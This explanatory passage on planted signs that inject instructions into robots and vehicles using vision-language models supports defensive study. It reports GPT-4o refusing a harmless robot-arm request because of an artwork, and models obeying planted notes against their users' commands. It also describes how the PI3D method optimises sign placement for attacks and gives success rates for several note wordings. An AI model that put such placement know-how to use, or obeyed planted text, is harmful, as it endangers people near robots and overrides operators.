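Someone with access to the command channel can pick a particular robot, watch what it does and send a new command if the first one fails, until the operator discovers the access and shuts it off. Someone who leaves a sign chooses only the place and may never learn whether it worked. Breaking into a server that commands many robots can affect more of them than a sign would, but a sign can affect robots that belong to different companies and share no network.

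### A simple model of exposure

The expected number of passes on which a sign changes a robot's plan is

$$E = \sum_i n_i \, d \, r_i \, o_i.$$

For each type of robot $i$, $n_i$ is the number of passes per day, $r_i$ is the chance that the robot reads the sign during a pass, and $o_i$ is the chance that it then obeys. The sign stays in place for $d$ days. Robots with the same model but different tasks should count as different types, since a note about baskets is irrelevant to a robot washing the floor. Multiplying each term by $h_i$, the chance that a changed plan injures someone or damages something, gives an estimate of harm.

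The formula counts passes, so a robot that goes by 20 times a day counts 20 times. Heavy traffic can make up for a low chance that a robot obeys the sign. For example, a sign that robots obey on 2% of passes changes about 20 plans a day in a corridor with 1,000 daily passes, while one that they obey on 86% of passes changes about four a day in a corridor with five daily passes.

The rates for the fake system update, one of the fruit-sorting notes, can serve as an example. Suppose robots pass the note 100 times and read it every time.

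| Model | Passes | Success rate of the note | Expected changed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 86% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 68% | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 63.8 |

The same note would change about two plans if all the robots used Qwen and 86 if they all used GPT-4o. If the robots in the table read the note on only half their passes, the total would fall to about 32.

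The 2% rate applies to this note and doesn't measure Qwen's resistance in general. *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026) reports that a different attack using text in images succeeded more than 82% of the time on several open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B. That attack was not tested on robots, but it shows that a company can conclude little about a model from its resistance to a single wording.

### Why 100 passes are not 100 independent trials

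Robots with the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If a note misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the next one that arrives with the same task and a similar view. This doesn't change the expected total, but it greatly changes how far the actual total may be from it. For $n$ passes with success rate $p$, the variance of the number of changed plans is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big],$$

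where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two passes. It is 0 if the passes are independent and 1 if they all turn out the same way.

In the 100 passes by robots that use Qwen, the expected number of changed plans is two, whether the passes are independent or perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4, and there is an 87% chance that the note changes at least one plan. If their correlation is 1, the standard deviation is 14, with a 98% chance that no plan changes and a 2% chance that all 100 do.

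The fruit-sorting trials don't measure this correlation, but they suggest that it may be high. The 90 trials behind each rate in the example used only nine different inputs, and Samarakoon and colleagues found that the layout of the table usually made much less difference than the command. Gemini's 68% could therefore mean that the note always worked with two of the three commands and almost never with the third. If a warehouse gives all its robots the same form of command, its own rate could be close to 100% or close to zero.

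A company that uses several models is less likely to have one note mislead its whole fleet, but more likely to have at least one robot that the note can mislead.

Even without this problem, these laboratory rates would be poor estimates for a street. The note lay under a fixed camera and concerned the task the robot was doing, whereas a passing robot may see a sign from the side for a second or two, among other notices. Ling and colleagues found that distance alone could greatly reduce the success rate. They also describe an assistant that directs people around a shopping centre. Each user may ask for a different place, so a sign that misdirects people looking for one restaurant affects only some requests.

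Laboratory rates can also be too low, because a robot may photograph the same sign many times during one pass. Getting real values for $r_i$ and $o_i$ would require running robots along the actual route and counting whole passes.

### Choosing where to put the sign

A sign on a wall is useful to an attacker only if a passing camera sees it clearly. *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes PI3D, a method that uses software to choose where to place an object with text on it, such as a whiteboard, note or billboard, so that a vision-language model (VLM) describes the place wrongly. In one example, a whiteboard in a suburban street leads the model to call the street a library.

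Six numbers describe where the object is, three for its position and three for the direction it faces. The software looks for the placement $\Theta$ with the highest score

$$J(\Theta) = Y(\Theta) - 0.3\,V(\Theta).$$

$Y$ is 1 if the model gives the false description and 0 if it doesn't. $V$ runs from 0 for a placement that looks physically natural to 1 for one that looks impossible, such as a board floating in the air. A placement that works scores at least 0.7 and one that fails scores at most 0, so appearance mainly affects the ranking of placements that work.

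For each trial, a VLM suggests four placements. To avoid testing every one, the software remembers earlier results and calculates how similar a new placement is to each old one:

$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{distance}^2}{(0.3\text{ m})^2} - \frac{\text{angle}^2}{(30^\circ)^2}\right).$$

If the new placement's similarities to those already tested add up to less than 0.2, the software tests it on a VLM. Otherwise, it estimates the score from the old results, giving the most similar placements the most weight. For example, if the software has tested only one placement, a board 30 centimetres from it at the same angle has a similarity of 0.37, so the software estimates the score. At 40 centimetres, the similarity is 0.17, so the software runs a test.

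Li and Chen used a virtual office, home and suburban neighbourhood. On a "robot route" made of straight lines, the camera took pictures in eight directions at each of 50 stops. On a "human route", it followed the irregular path of a person exploring the scene. One VLM helped choose the placement, and a second, different VLM described the pictures. The table shows how often the second model gave the false description or one that leaned towards it.

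| Model attacked | Route | One suggested placement | Best of four random placements | PI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Robot | 51.8% | 56.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Human | 54.1% | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Robot | 46.4% | 55.3% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human | 52.8% | 56.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Robot | 32.5% | 41.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human | 28.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% |

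Placement mattered most against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest of the three models, where PI3D nearly doubled the success rate of a single suggestion. The attacker didn't need to test placements on the model under attack, which matters because different robots will pass the same sign. Artificial motion blur reduced success rates against the other two models from about 65% to 55% or 57%.

The software seems to have chosen a new placement for each trial, so these rates probably don't mean that one fixed board worked in about 60% of pictures along a route. The robot-route camera looked in eight directions at every stop, so a board on a single wall would have been out of view in most pictures. Li and Chen suggest that PI3D did well on both routes because it tends to choose walls and signposts, which a camera can see from many angles. This is plausible, but the success of *CHAI*'s many-view signs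 on new pictures is more direct evidence that one sign can work from several views.

In the real-world tests, the researchers wrote the text on an object and put it where GPT-4o-mini suggested. The models gave or leaned towards the false description in the following shares of pictures.

| Place | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 76.3% | 56.0% |
| Office | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Outdoors | 50.3% | 43.3% |
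| All | 55.8% | 52.3% |

The test used 216 pictures, including copies the researchers had altered in five ways, such as by blurring, cropping or rotating them. If every photograph had five altered copies, there were only 36 originals. GPT-4o-mini also chose the placements when it was the model being tested, which may have helped the attack in the home.

Standard warnings to the models helped only partly. When the researchers told the models to ignore instructions in the picture, the attack still succeeded in 43% to 49% of cases in the virtual scenes. A check for floating text and other impossible geometry lowered the success rate to between 39% and 42%. A check that the object looked consistent from one picture to the next left it at about 50%. A real board would easily pass the consistency check because it is physically on the wall.

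All these figures are counts of scene descriptions, and no robot moved in response to those descriptions. A robot that mistakes a street for a library might plan badly, or it might do what it would have done anyway.

### What ends or prolongs the exposure

How long a sign stays up can matter as much as how well it works. If the chance that someone removes it is $q$ each day, it lasts $1/q$ days on average. At a 10% daily chance, it would last ten days on average and, with 100 passes a day, change about 638 plans in the mixed fleet from the earlier example. At 50%, it would last two days on average and change about 128 plans.

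A less obvious sign may do more damage if it stays up longer, even if a smaller share of passing robots obey it. Li and Chen compared an explicit order to disregard earlier instructions with a text that merely implied the wrong location. Against GPT-4o-mini, the order worked in 66.9% of cases and the hint in 44.6%. With the same traffic, the hint would affect more robots in total if it stayed up more than one and a half times as long. A VLM rated the hint only slightly more natural, at 67.8 out of 100 compared with 61.5 for the order.

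People's reactions are harder to predict. Twelve participants rated the physical realism of pictures from the virtual scenes on a scale from 1 to 7. PI3D's placements averaged 4.6, compared with 3.7 for single suggestions. These ratings don't measure how many people would take the whiteboard down or report it, because someone can find a whiteboard realistic and still wonder why it has an order to a robot on it.

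Weather shortens the life of a paper sign by soaking it, fading the ink or blowing it away. *CHAI* did not test this damage, because its artificial rain changed the picture but left the sign intact. A parked trolley or a queue of people can hide a sign for a while, but passing robots can see it again once the trolley or people move. A sign that is too dirty for a camera to read from 5 metres may still be legible to a robot that comes closer.

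In one day, a model update can change how a whole fleet responds to a planted sign. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, updates the cloud models that analyse Spot's inspection pictures without customers having to install anything. An update could make an old sign harmless, or make robots obey one they had ignored for months. In the smart-glasses tests, a newer Gemini model resisted some signs better and others worse, which suggests that both can happen.

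Taking the sign down doesn't help a robot that has already gone the wrong way, just as robot arms often failed to recover after an adversarial patch disappeared. It may not help later robots either if the first one has recorded the sign in a shared map or memory. If a sign is up for one day and a shared map keeps its instruction for another week, the exposure lasts eight days. Robots could also act on the instruction without passing close enough to read the sign, so the chance of reading it, $r_i$, would no longer limit the attack.

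Some vehicles share maps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the company's detailed maps to a "mental memory" and reports that an AI system updates them continuously. The document doesn't specify what text the maps store or how many cars must detect a new sign before it is added, so it isn't evidence that a planted sign could spread through shared maps.

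A map can also help defend against planted signs. Waymo's maps let the onboard computer focus on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The car can therefore detect that a sign wasn't there before, though that alone won't show whether the sign is genuine. A shared memory would also let an operator remove a false entry for every robot by deleting it once.

### Which robots and vehicles pass scene text to a language model

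Spot's inspection software is the clearest example in commercial service. Since 8 April 2026, according to Boston Dynamics, Google's Gemini models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, have analysed the inspection pictures of all customers enrolled in its AIVI-Learning service. The models read gauges and digital displays, so they have to interpret text and numbers in the scene. They also look for spills, dangerous debris and damaged conveyor belts.

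The announcement describes analyzing pictures but doesn't state that the answers steer the robot. A planted label beside a gauge might therefore cause a false reading, and any harm would depend on how people or other software used that reading.

Spot has also carried out a to-do list handwritten on a whiteboard, in a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon. Engineers at Boston Dynamics connected the robot to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which could call only a few fixed tools for moving between locations, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and putting down objects. Because of those limits, a stranger's note couldn't give the robot new abilities, but it could still lead the robot to misuse the ones it had. The company describes the system as experimental and "not a hardened application".

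A car's camera images, including any signs in them, may reach a VLM even when the company doesn't say what the model does with the words. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a VLM that Waymo trained using Gemini and then adapted to driving, which takes in camera data and helps with rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, for example, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The full models are too large to run in the car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour on board.

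The 2026 article adds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and instead provide "hints". A separate system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That should stop a planted sign from sending the car into a wall, but it might allow an unnecessary detour along a legal route. Neither article says whether a written notice would lead the VLM to suggest such a detour.

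Some makers use the name VLA for systems that skip the language step. According to XPENG (2026), earlier VLAs for cars reasoned in language about what they saw before choosing an action, while its VLA 2.0 goes directly from vision to action. A sign's words would therefore reach the system only as part of the image. XPENG says the system needs human supervision. Monika reports in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* that the company's chief executive said users would start to receive it in March 2026.

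Li Auto reported in an April 2026 filing that its i8 and i6 cars come with its own "VLA Driver large model" as standard. As XPENG's system shows, the name isn't enough to tell whether the car turns a scene into language. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, lists extending "reasoning" beyond destination handling as an upcoming improvement. This could involve a language model, but the word "reasoning" alone is not evidence that it does.

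These documents confirm that commercial robots and cars now send camera images to VLMs. Spot is the only system for which they confirm that the model's work includes reading text, and the robot acted on written instructions only in the experimental demonstration. They include no estimate of how likely any of these systems is to read and obey a stranger's sign.

### Attacks outside research

All the planted signs described so far were part of experiments, and none was a confirmed attack on a robot in ordinary service. The activists who stopped robotaxis in San Francisco used traffic cones that carried no message for the car. The articles from Boston Dynamics, Waymo and XPENG do not mention any attacks using planted signs, but a company is unlikely to report one while announcing a new feature.

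A lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that nobody has tried this attack. A robot that follows a planted sign may look like it has made an ordinary mistake, particularly if it only goes to the wrong shelf or takes a longer route. A cleaner may throw the sign away before anyone connects it to the robot's behavior. A company with many robots would be more likely to notice, because several of them would make the same unexpected change of plan at the same place.

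## Telling planted text from genuine warnings

A robot that ignored all text in its surroundings would be immune to written commands from strangers, but it would also pick up a toy marked as freshly painted and drive past a no-entry sign. If it obeyed all text, anyone could give it orders by writing a sign. Wording alone isn't enough to decide which text to trust, because a false warning can repeat a genuine one word for word.

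### Two opposite errors

Chang and colleagues illustrate trust boundary confusion with three driving scenes, each containing a sign with an instruction to turn right. In one, the sign leads the car around a roadblock. In another, it points drivers to parking and is irrelevant to the trip. In the last, somebody has put it where a right turn leads off a cliff.

A fail-closed error here means that a robot ignores text it should have heeded, and a fail-open error means that it follows text it should have ignored. The term "fail-closed" is easy to misread because a lock that fails closed stays locked, which is usually the cautious outcome, while a robot that fails closed ignores a warning and may drive into a blocked road.

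Their definitions depend on the plan that results. Let $A(u, s)$ be the robot's plan given the user's instruction $u$ and a sign $s$, let $C$ be the safety rules, and read $\models$ as "satisfies". Then

$$s \text{ is helpful if } A(u,s) \models C, \qquad s \text{ is misleading if } A(u,s) \not\models u \ \text{ or } \ A(u,s) \not\models C.$$

The definitions of helpful and misleading text overlap. If a robot leaves a toy alone because a notice warns of wet paint, its plan satisfies the safety rules but not the user's instruction, so the notice is both helpful and misleading. The notice would also count as both if the paint were dry and the warning false. Chang and colleagues checked their test texts by hand, so the overlap probably had little effect on their figures. But a warning can't be judged true or false from the robot's plan, since that depends on whether the paint is wet.

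### How seven models treated helpful and misleading text

Chang and colleagues tested misleading and helpful text with the same pictures and instructions. For a household robot, they used 25 pictures of rooms, each with four user instructions, three misleading texts and one helpful notice. They tested 100 of the 400 possible combinations. One misleading text told the robot to throw away the bank card it was holding. They also tested image-editing software on 250 cases, where the helpful texts were copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. In both settings, they added the text digitally in white letters in the bottom right corner of the picture, so it wasn't attached to any object.

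The score measures whether a plan's steps, content and meaning are closer to the goal in the text or to the user's goal. Every plan therefore counts as closer to one goal or the other, even a plan to stop and ask the operator, which may be the best response to an unclear notice.

The table shows the percentage of texts that each model followed, with and without the defence described below.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
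|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

These figures seem to come from image editing rather than robots. The accompanying accuracy rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 cases but not 100.

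Without the defence, five of the seven models followed fewer than 10% of the helpful texts, although most could read them. Chang and colleagues write that most models were more susceptible to misleading text than to helpful text, especially in the robot setting. That may be true of the robot results, which they present in a chart, but in this table only Claude followed misleading text more often than helpful text.

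Making text more noticeable can also make a model more likely to follow misleading text. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o, adding words of warning raised the share of helpful texts the model followed from 56% to 65%, and the share of misleading ones from 8% to 19%.

### Wet paint and a distracting artwork

Chang and colleagues also tested two cases on a real robot arm, a JetCobot, with GPT-4o as its planner. In one, a user unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box. GPT-4o planned the move despite the warning. In the other, a nearby artwork contained words about stopping and looking around, and GPT-4o raised a safety alert and refused a harmless request. With the defence, the system warned the user about the paint and ignored the artwork.

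These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often either error happens. But the same model made both errors, so simply giving text more or less weight would have fixed one and probably worsened the other. The artwork case also shows that text can mislead a robot even if nobody put it there to do so.

### Reading the text before judging it

The defence calls a VLM three times. An observation step lists all the text and symbols in the picture. A judgment step compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety norms for the setting, and labels them helpful or misleading. An execution step writes the plan. If the label is "misleading", the model is told to ignore the text and follow the user. If it is "helpful", the software hides the user's instruction and the model plans from the sign's restrictions alone.

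Both added steps are necessary. With observation alone, Gemini followed 36% of misleading texts, up from 5.5% before, so writing out the text made the model more likely to act on it. With judgment alone, Gemini followed almost no text, helpful or misleading. With both steps, it followed every helpful text and 0.7% of the misleading ones.

Chang and colleagues report that the defence preserves over 95% of helpful cues and reduces the success rate of misleading text to about 3%. In the table, four of the seven models exceed 95% on helpful cues, but DeepSeek's poor result lowers the average to 88%. The average success rate of misleading text fell only from 4% to 1%, because most models already ignored it. The larger benefit was that models followed helpful cues more often, with the average rising from 19% to 88%. The defence reduced attack success more when the attacks used stronger wording.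 For the most effective combination tried on GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 29% to under 1%.

By comparison, a filter that removed every visible instruction stopped all the misleading texts and all the helpful ones.

The test texts made judgment easier than it would be in a real building. The helpful ones were warnings or prohibitions, while the misleading ones proposed a different task. A judge that accepted every prohibition and rejected every new task would score almost perfectly without checking whether any notice was true. But one of the most effective fruit-sorting notes was worded as a safety prohibition against using the correct basket. If the judgment step accepted such a note, the robot could no longer weigh it against the user's instruction, so the defence would make the attack worse.

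Judging whether a sign is planted works better when the rest of the image contradicts it. In a version of *CHAI*'s landing test, the sign said a roof was safe, but the defence compared that claim with the people visible on the roof and chose another roof.

### What the robustness guarantee covers

Chang and colleagues also claim a two-part guarantee. One part is that an attacker has to deceive the observation and judgment steps separately. This makes sense for hidden noise, but someone who plants a readable sign wants the observation step to copy it correctly and only has to deceive the judgment step. All three steps also use the same model, so their mistakes may coincide. Once copied, the sign becomes ordinary text in the next prompt, where it can act as a second injection.

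The other part uses randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. In the standard version, if that answer has a probability of at least $p$, no change to the picture smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values.

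Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 99%. Then $R$ is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or about 0.58. Black letters that cover 500 pixels of white paper change 1,500 colour values by 1 each, a total change of $\sqrt{1500} \approx 39$, which is more than 60 times the limit. The guarantee can therefore cover faint noise but not a readable sign. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, so a robot's wrong answer could be just as stable as a right one.

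In their own tests, stronger misleading noise succeeded despite the defence in 34% to 56% of cases when the attacker had white-box access to Qwen. Compressing the pictures reduced this to between 3% and 8%, but compression leaves large printed letters readable.

### Three simpler defences

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler measures on all 20 of their fruit-sorting notes. The first added an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. The second sent the picture, the command and the proposed plan to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to correct the plan if necessary. The third used text recognition to find writing in the picture and covered it with a plain colour. The table shows how often the notes still worked, in per cent.

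| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second check | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Text covered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The instruction cut attack success by 75% to 100%, and the second check cut it by 85% to 100%. Covering the text reduced attack success to zero in 5,400 trials.

The remaining failures were concentrated in a few notes. When the command stated the full sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two notes every time despite the instruction. One said the blue basket was out of service, the other forbade its use, and together they account for 60 of its roughly 120 remaining failures. The second check failed mainly on safety claims with Gemini and on authority claims with GPT-4o. A second call to the same model isn't an independent check, because its input is the same picture with the same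 note.

Covering the text works regardless of how the model would have responded to it, as long as the software finds the text. The notes at the fruit table were printed clearly and photographed from above. Chang and colleagues note that text recognition often fails on low-contrast lettering, and an attacker could look for lettering that the planner can read but the text detector misses.

None of the three measures reduced the models' accuracy on the sorting task when the note was harmless. But the task never required reading, so the test couldn't show whether ignoring text would make a robot worse at tasks that do. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may need to read shelf labels, food packaging or medicine labels. Covering only loose notes would help by leaving product labels visible, but an attacker could get around this by putting a sticker on the product.

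The notes were also written without these defences in mind. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test the defences against notes optimized to evade them, and leave this to future work.

### The cost of distrusting warnings

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) measured a similar problem with speech. They gave four VLMs (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B) pictures of homes, a household task and a transcript of nearby sounds with short false warnings added. When the prompt treated the sound as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the simulated robot in an average of 68% of trials.

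Telling the models to treat all sound as unreliable reduced this to 12%, but they then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. The set-up partly explains this result, because a model that receives only the words can't respond differently to true and false warnings with the same wording.

Counting only stops also made the defence look better than it was. Qwen stopped in 10% of trials with this prompt, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. It failed to continue the task in about two thirds of trials even without a false warning, so the attack caused only some of these failures.

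How much evidence a robot should require before it acts on a notice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the notice is genuine, $L_{\text{miss}}$ the loss from ignoring a genuine notice and $L_{\text{false}}$ the loss from obeying a false one. Obeying has the lower expected loss when

$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose a robot loses two minutes if it stops needlessly to ask about wet paint, and an hour if it smears the paint. It should stop if the notice has more than a $2/62$, or 3%, chance of being genuine. A drone that ignores a genuine sign declaring a roof safe to land on might lose five more minutes searching, while obeying a false one might be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. The drone should then land only if the sign has more than a 99.9% chance of being genuine.

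This supports a rule that text from an unknown source may make a robot more cautious but may not give it a new task or remove a precaution. Anyone could still stop the robot with a false warning, which matters most where stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

### Signing the task instead of the sign

When Steinberg and Gal prompted their models to act only on registered voices, false warnings still stopped the robot in 58% of trials. The models read transcripts, which don't contain the voice, so they couldn't check who was speaking. Software outside the model has to make that check and enforce the rule.

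*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that the operator digitally sign the robot's task. The operator's device signs the task with a secret key, and the robot uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signed task lists the permitted actions, objects and areas, limits on values such as speed and force, and an expiry time.

In one example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The notice could be genuine, planted or out of date. The route to 103 is safe, so a filter that looks for dangerous movements would allow the change. But the operator signed a task that names Station 101, and text read by the camera can't authorize a new destination. The robot can stop, ask the operator or wait for a newly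 signed task.

An ordinary program, rather than a language model, compares each proposed action $a$ with the signed task $M$:

$$\text{Auth}(M, a) = C_1(M, a) \wedge C_2(M, a) \wedge \dots \wedge C_m(M, a).$$

Each $C_j$ is one check, such as whether the destination is on the list, and all of them must pass. A separate program checks whether the action is physically safe.

In 240 trials, false text from sources such as signs, documents or speech led the planner to violate the signed task 109 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program blocked all 109 actions. This confirms that it worked as designed, but the trials counted only the violations it was built to detect. The trials used no robot or simulator, and only seven hand-made legitimate actions tested whether the program blocked too much.

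The program can enforce only the conditions written into the signed task. In an early run, it let the robot return to its base when the battery wasn't low, because nobody had included that condition. It also can't detect when the robot's vision software misidentifies an object. If a sticker makes the software identify a mug as the requested bottle, the proposed action names a bottle and passes the check.

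A building manager could digitally sign notices, for instance by printing a code on them that robots can verify. An attacker couldn't forge the code but could photocopy it, so the signed data would have to include the notice's location and an expiry date. A painter who writes a genuine warning by hand probably won't sign it this way, so robots would still need to respond cautiously to unsigned notices.

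### Maps, sensors and limits on movement

A map of a building's permanent signs omits temporary warnings such as wet paint, so it is more useful for checking permissions than warnings. If a new sign marks a closed corridor as open, the robot can follow its map until the operator confirms the change.

Robots can use sensors to check some claims directly. In Steinberg and Gal's trials, a warning about an overheating motor stopped the robot 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a warning about liquid on the floor. They suggest that the models could check the picture for liquid but had no motor temperature to check. A temperature reading would show whether the motor was overheating.

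Evidence that a warning is genuine has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. Two different false warnings stopped Qwen in 90% of trials, while a single repeated warning stopped it in 46%, apparently because the model treated the different warnings as separate evidence. Two planted signs might have the same effect, though the study didn't test signs.

Fixed limits on a robot's movement work even if it can't tell who wrote a sign. A 60-kilogram robot has 67.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second and 7.5 joules at 0.5, so a speed limit makes a collision less harmful whatever caused it. Such limits need to be outside the planner, because false text can lead a planner to exceed a limit in its task. In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, this happened in all 20 attempts with Qwen2.5 7B and in 3 of 20 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

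A speed limit can't stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine, so Chepuri and Srivastava check the task separately. Limits can also keep a robot from responding correctly in an emergency, such as when a genuine evacuation notice directs it out of its permitted area. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help.

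### Why streets are harder than warehouses

Burbano and colleagues object that authentication works only where designers know in advance whom the robot should trust, such as members of a household. On a public street or in a disaster zone, a robot may need to follow someone it has never met. Their example is flaggers, road workers who direct traffic with signs and whose directions self-driving cars already struggle to follow. Turning off text reading would remove much of the reason for using a VLM. They conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission.

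Robots can partly meet the objection by authenticating only the instructions that give them new authority. A car can stop for a flagger without knowing who the flagger is, because stopping for a false request usually does little harm. If a sign tells the car to go, the car can first check that the way is clear. The decision is harder when a flagger directs traffic into the opposite lane, because obeying means breaking a rule that normally keeps people safe. The car could ask a remote operator, or road authorities could give their crews a signal that cars can verify. Neither helps in a disaster zone without a network or an agreed list of authorities.

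The alternative, relying on the robot's judgment, can also fail. In *CHAI*'s test with the parked robotic car, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision but still followed the sign. Signed tasks may not suit a street, but they are practical in warehouses and hospitals, which usually have a known operator and a limited set of tasks.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attack signs may fail against signs designed to get around it. Researchers test for this with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

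*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests for adversarial patches by checking whether the robot's appearance in the camera picture agrees with the robot's own sense of its position. When the researchers required a patch to leave the model's internal representation of the robot undisturbed, the attack became about as weak as a patch of random noise. They also report that the detector was difficult to evade even for an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. A readable sign doesn't have to disturb how the robot appears to the model, so this check probably wouldn't detect one.

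The evidence is thinner for text in images. *Repeat-After-Me* tested simple defences on general VLMs. The best combination, which included text recognition, reduced attack success to between 5% and 21% on three models. But the researchers had optimized the images only against undefended models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which deals with software that uses websites, cites earlier work in which attacks tailored to prompt-injection defences broke them.

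Chang and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but did not test any. Chepuri and Srivastava's attacker adapted to the planner's answers but not to the program that checks them. An attacker who knew that program would look for ways to cause harm within the signed task, such as mislabelling an object or planting a false warning that makes the robot wait.

A defence that stops 97% of new signs may still offer little protection against an attacker who can test dozens of signs in advance and use each failure to improve the next attempt, as *CHAI*'s search does.

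## Recording and replay to show that a sign caused the harm

Some planted signs will get past a robot's defences, and after an accident someone has to work out whether a sign caused it. Finding a sign nearby doesn't prove that it did, because the robot may never have read it or may have made the same mistake without it. The attacker may also have removed the sign to destroy evidence, as Burbano and colleagues assume, so the robot's stored pictures may be the only record of it.

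An investigator can test whether a suspected sign affected the robot's action by removing the sign from the recorded input, running the model on it again, and checking whether the action changes. This method, called counterfactual replay, works only if the robot kept the right records.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Camera frame sent to the model | Whether the sign was in view and legible |
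| Text or scene description taken from the frame | Whether the software read the words correctly |
| Operator's command | What the robot should have been doing |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and stored memory | Which rules applied, and whether the robot still remembered an earlier sign |
| Model version and settings | Which model to use for the replay |
| Plan | What the model decided |
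| Motor commands and measured movement | Whether the robot carried out the plan |

If the robot recorded only its plan and movement, an investigator could not tell whether a planted sign, a mistaken command or a software fault caused the harm. Recording its memory also matters because hostile text stored there can influence later plans without further action by the attacker, as Nagaraja and colleagues point out.

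Their April 2026 threat model also found that no component of the robot system they analysed keeps tamper-evident logs, in which later changes would be detectable. The external camera doesn't authenticate its frames or sign their timestamps, and the cloud service provides no proof of which answer its model gave. After an accident, nobody could reliably trace an unsafe action to the operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor input or interference with the network. The finding concerns one design, so it doesn't show how many commercial robots lack such logs.

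*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it decays. The contents of the processor's memory disappear first, followed by the context window, which is everything the model received in one request. The model's parameters and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the company that developed the model. For a planted sign, the context window is the most useful of these, but it is usually lost when the request ends unless the robot's software logs it.

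### A flight recorder for robots

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", so called because they consider it unethical to run a robot without one. It would record sensor data, motor commands and the robot's decisions. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with two colour cameras, the record would include compressed camera images taken at intervals, sound, and the text produced by its speech recogniser.

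The box would overwrite its oldest data when full, as an aircraft's recorder does. Aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

Investigators would use the records for why-because analysis, in which they draw a graph of events and link two of them only if the second would not have happened without the first. In a fictional example, an elderly woman falls while reaching into a cupboard, and her robot doesn't call for help. The graph shows that the robot did not cause the fall, and that it didn't call for help because of several faults, including a lost wireless connection and sensors that a cleaner had probably damaged with disinfectant. In a case with a planted sign, investigators would likewise need to separate the sign's effects from those of other faults, since a sign might send a robot down the wrong corridor,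 where a faulty brake then causes a collision.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) followed with a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The standard requires only timestamps, the record's size and a checksum in each record of the robot's operation. The camera frame, the text command and the robot's decision are optional, so a robot could comply without keeping anything that would reveal a planted sign.

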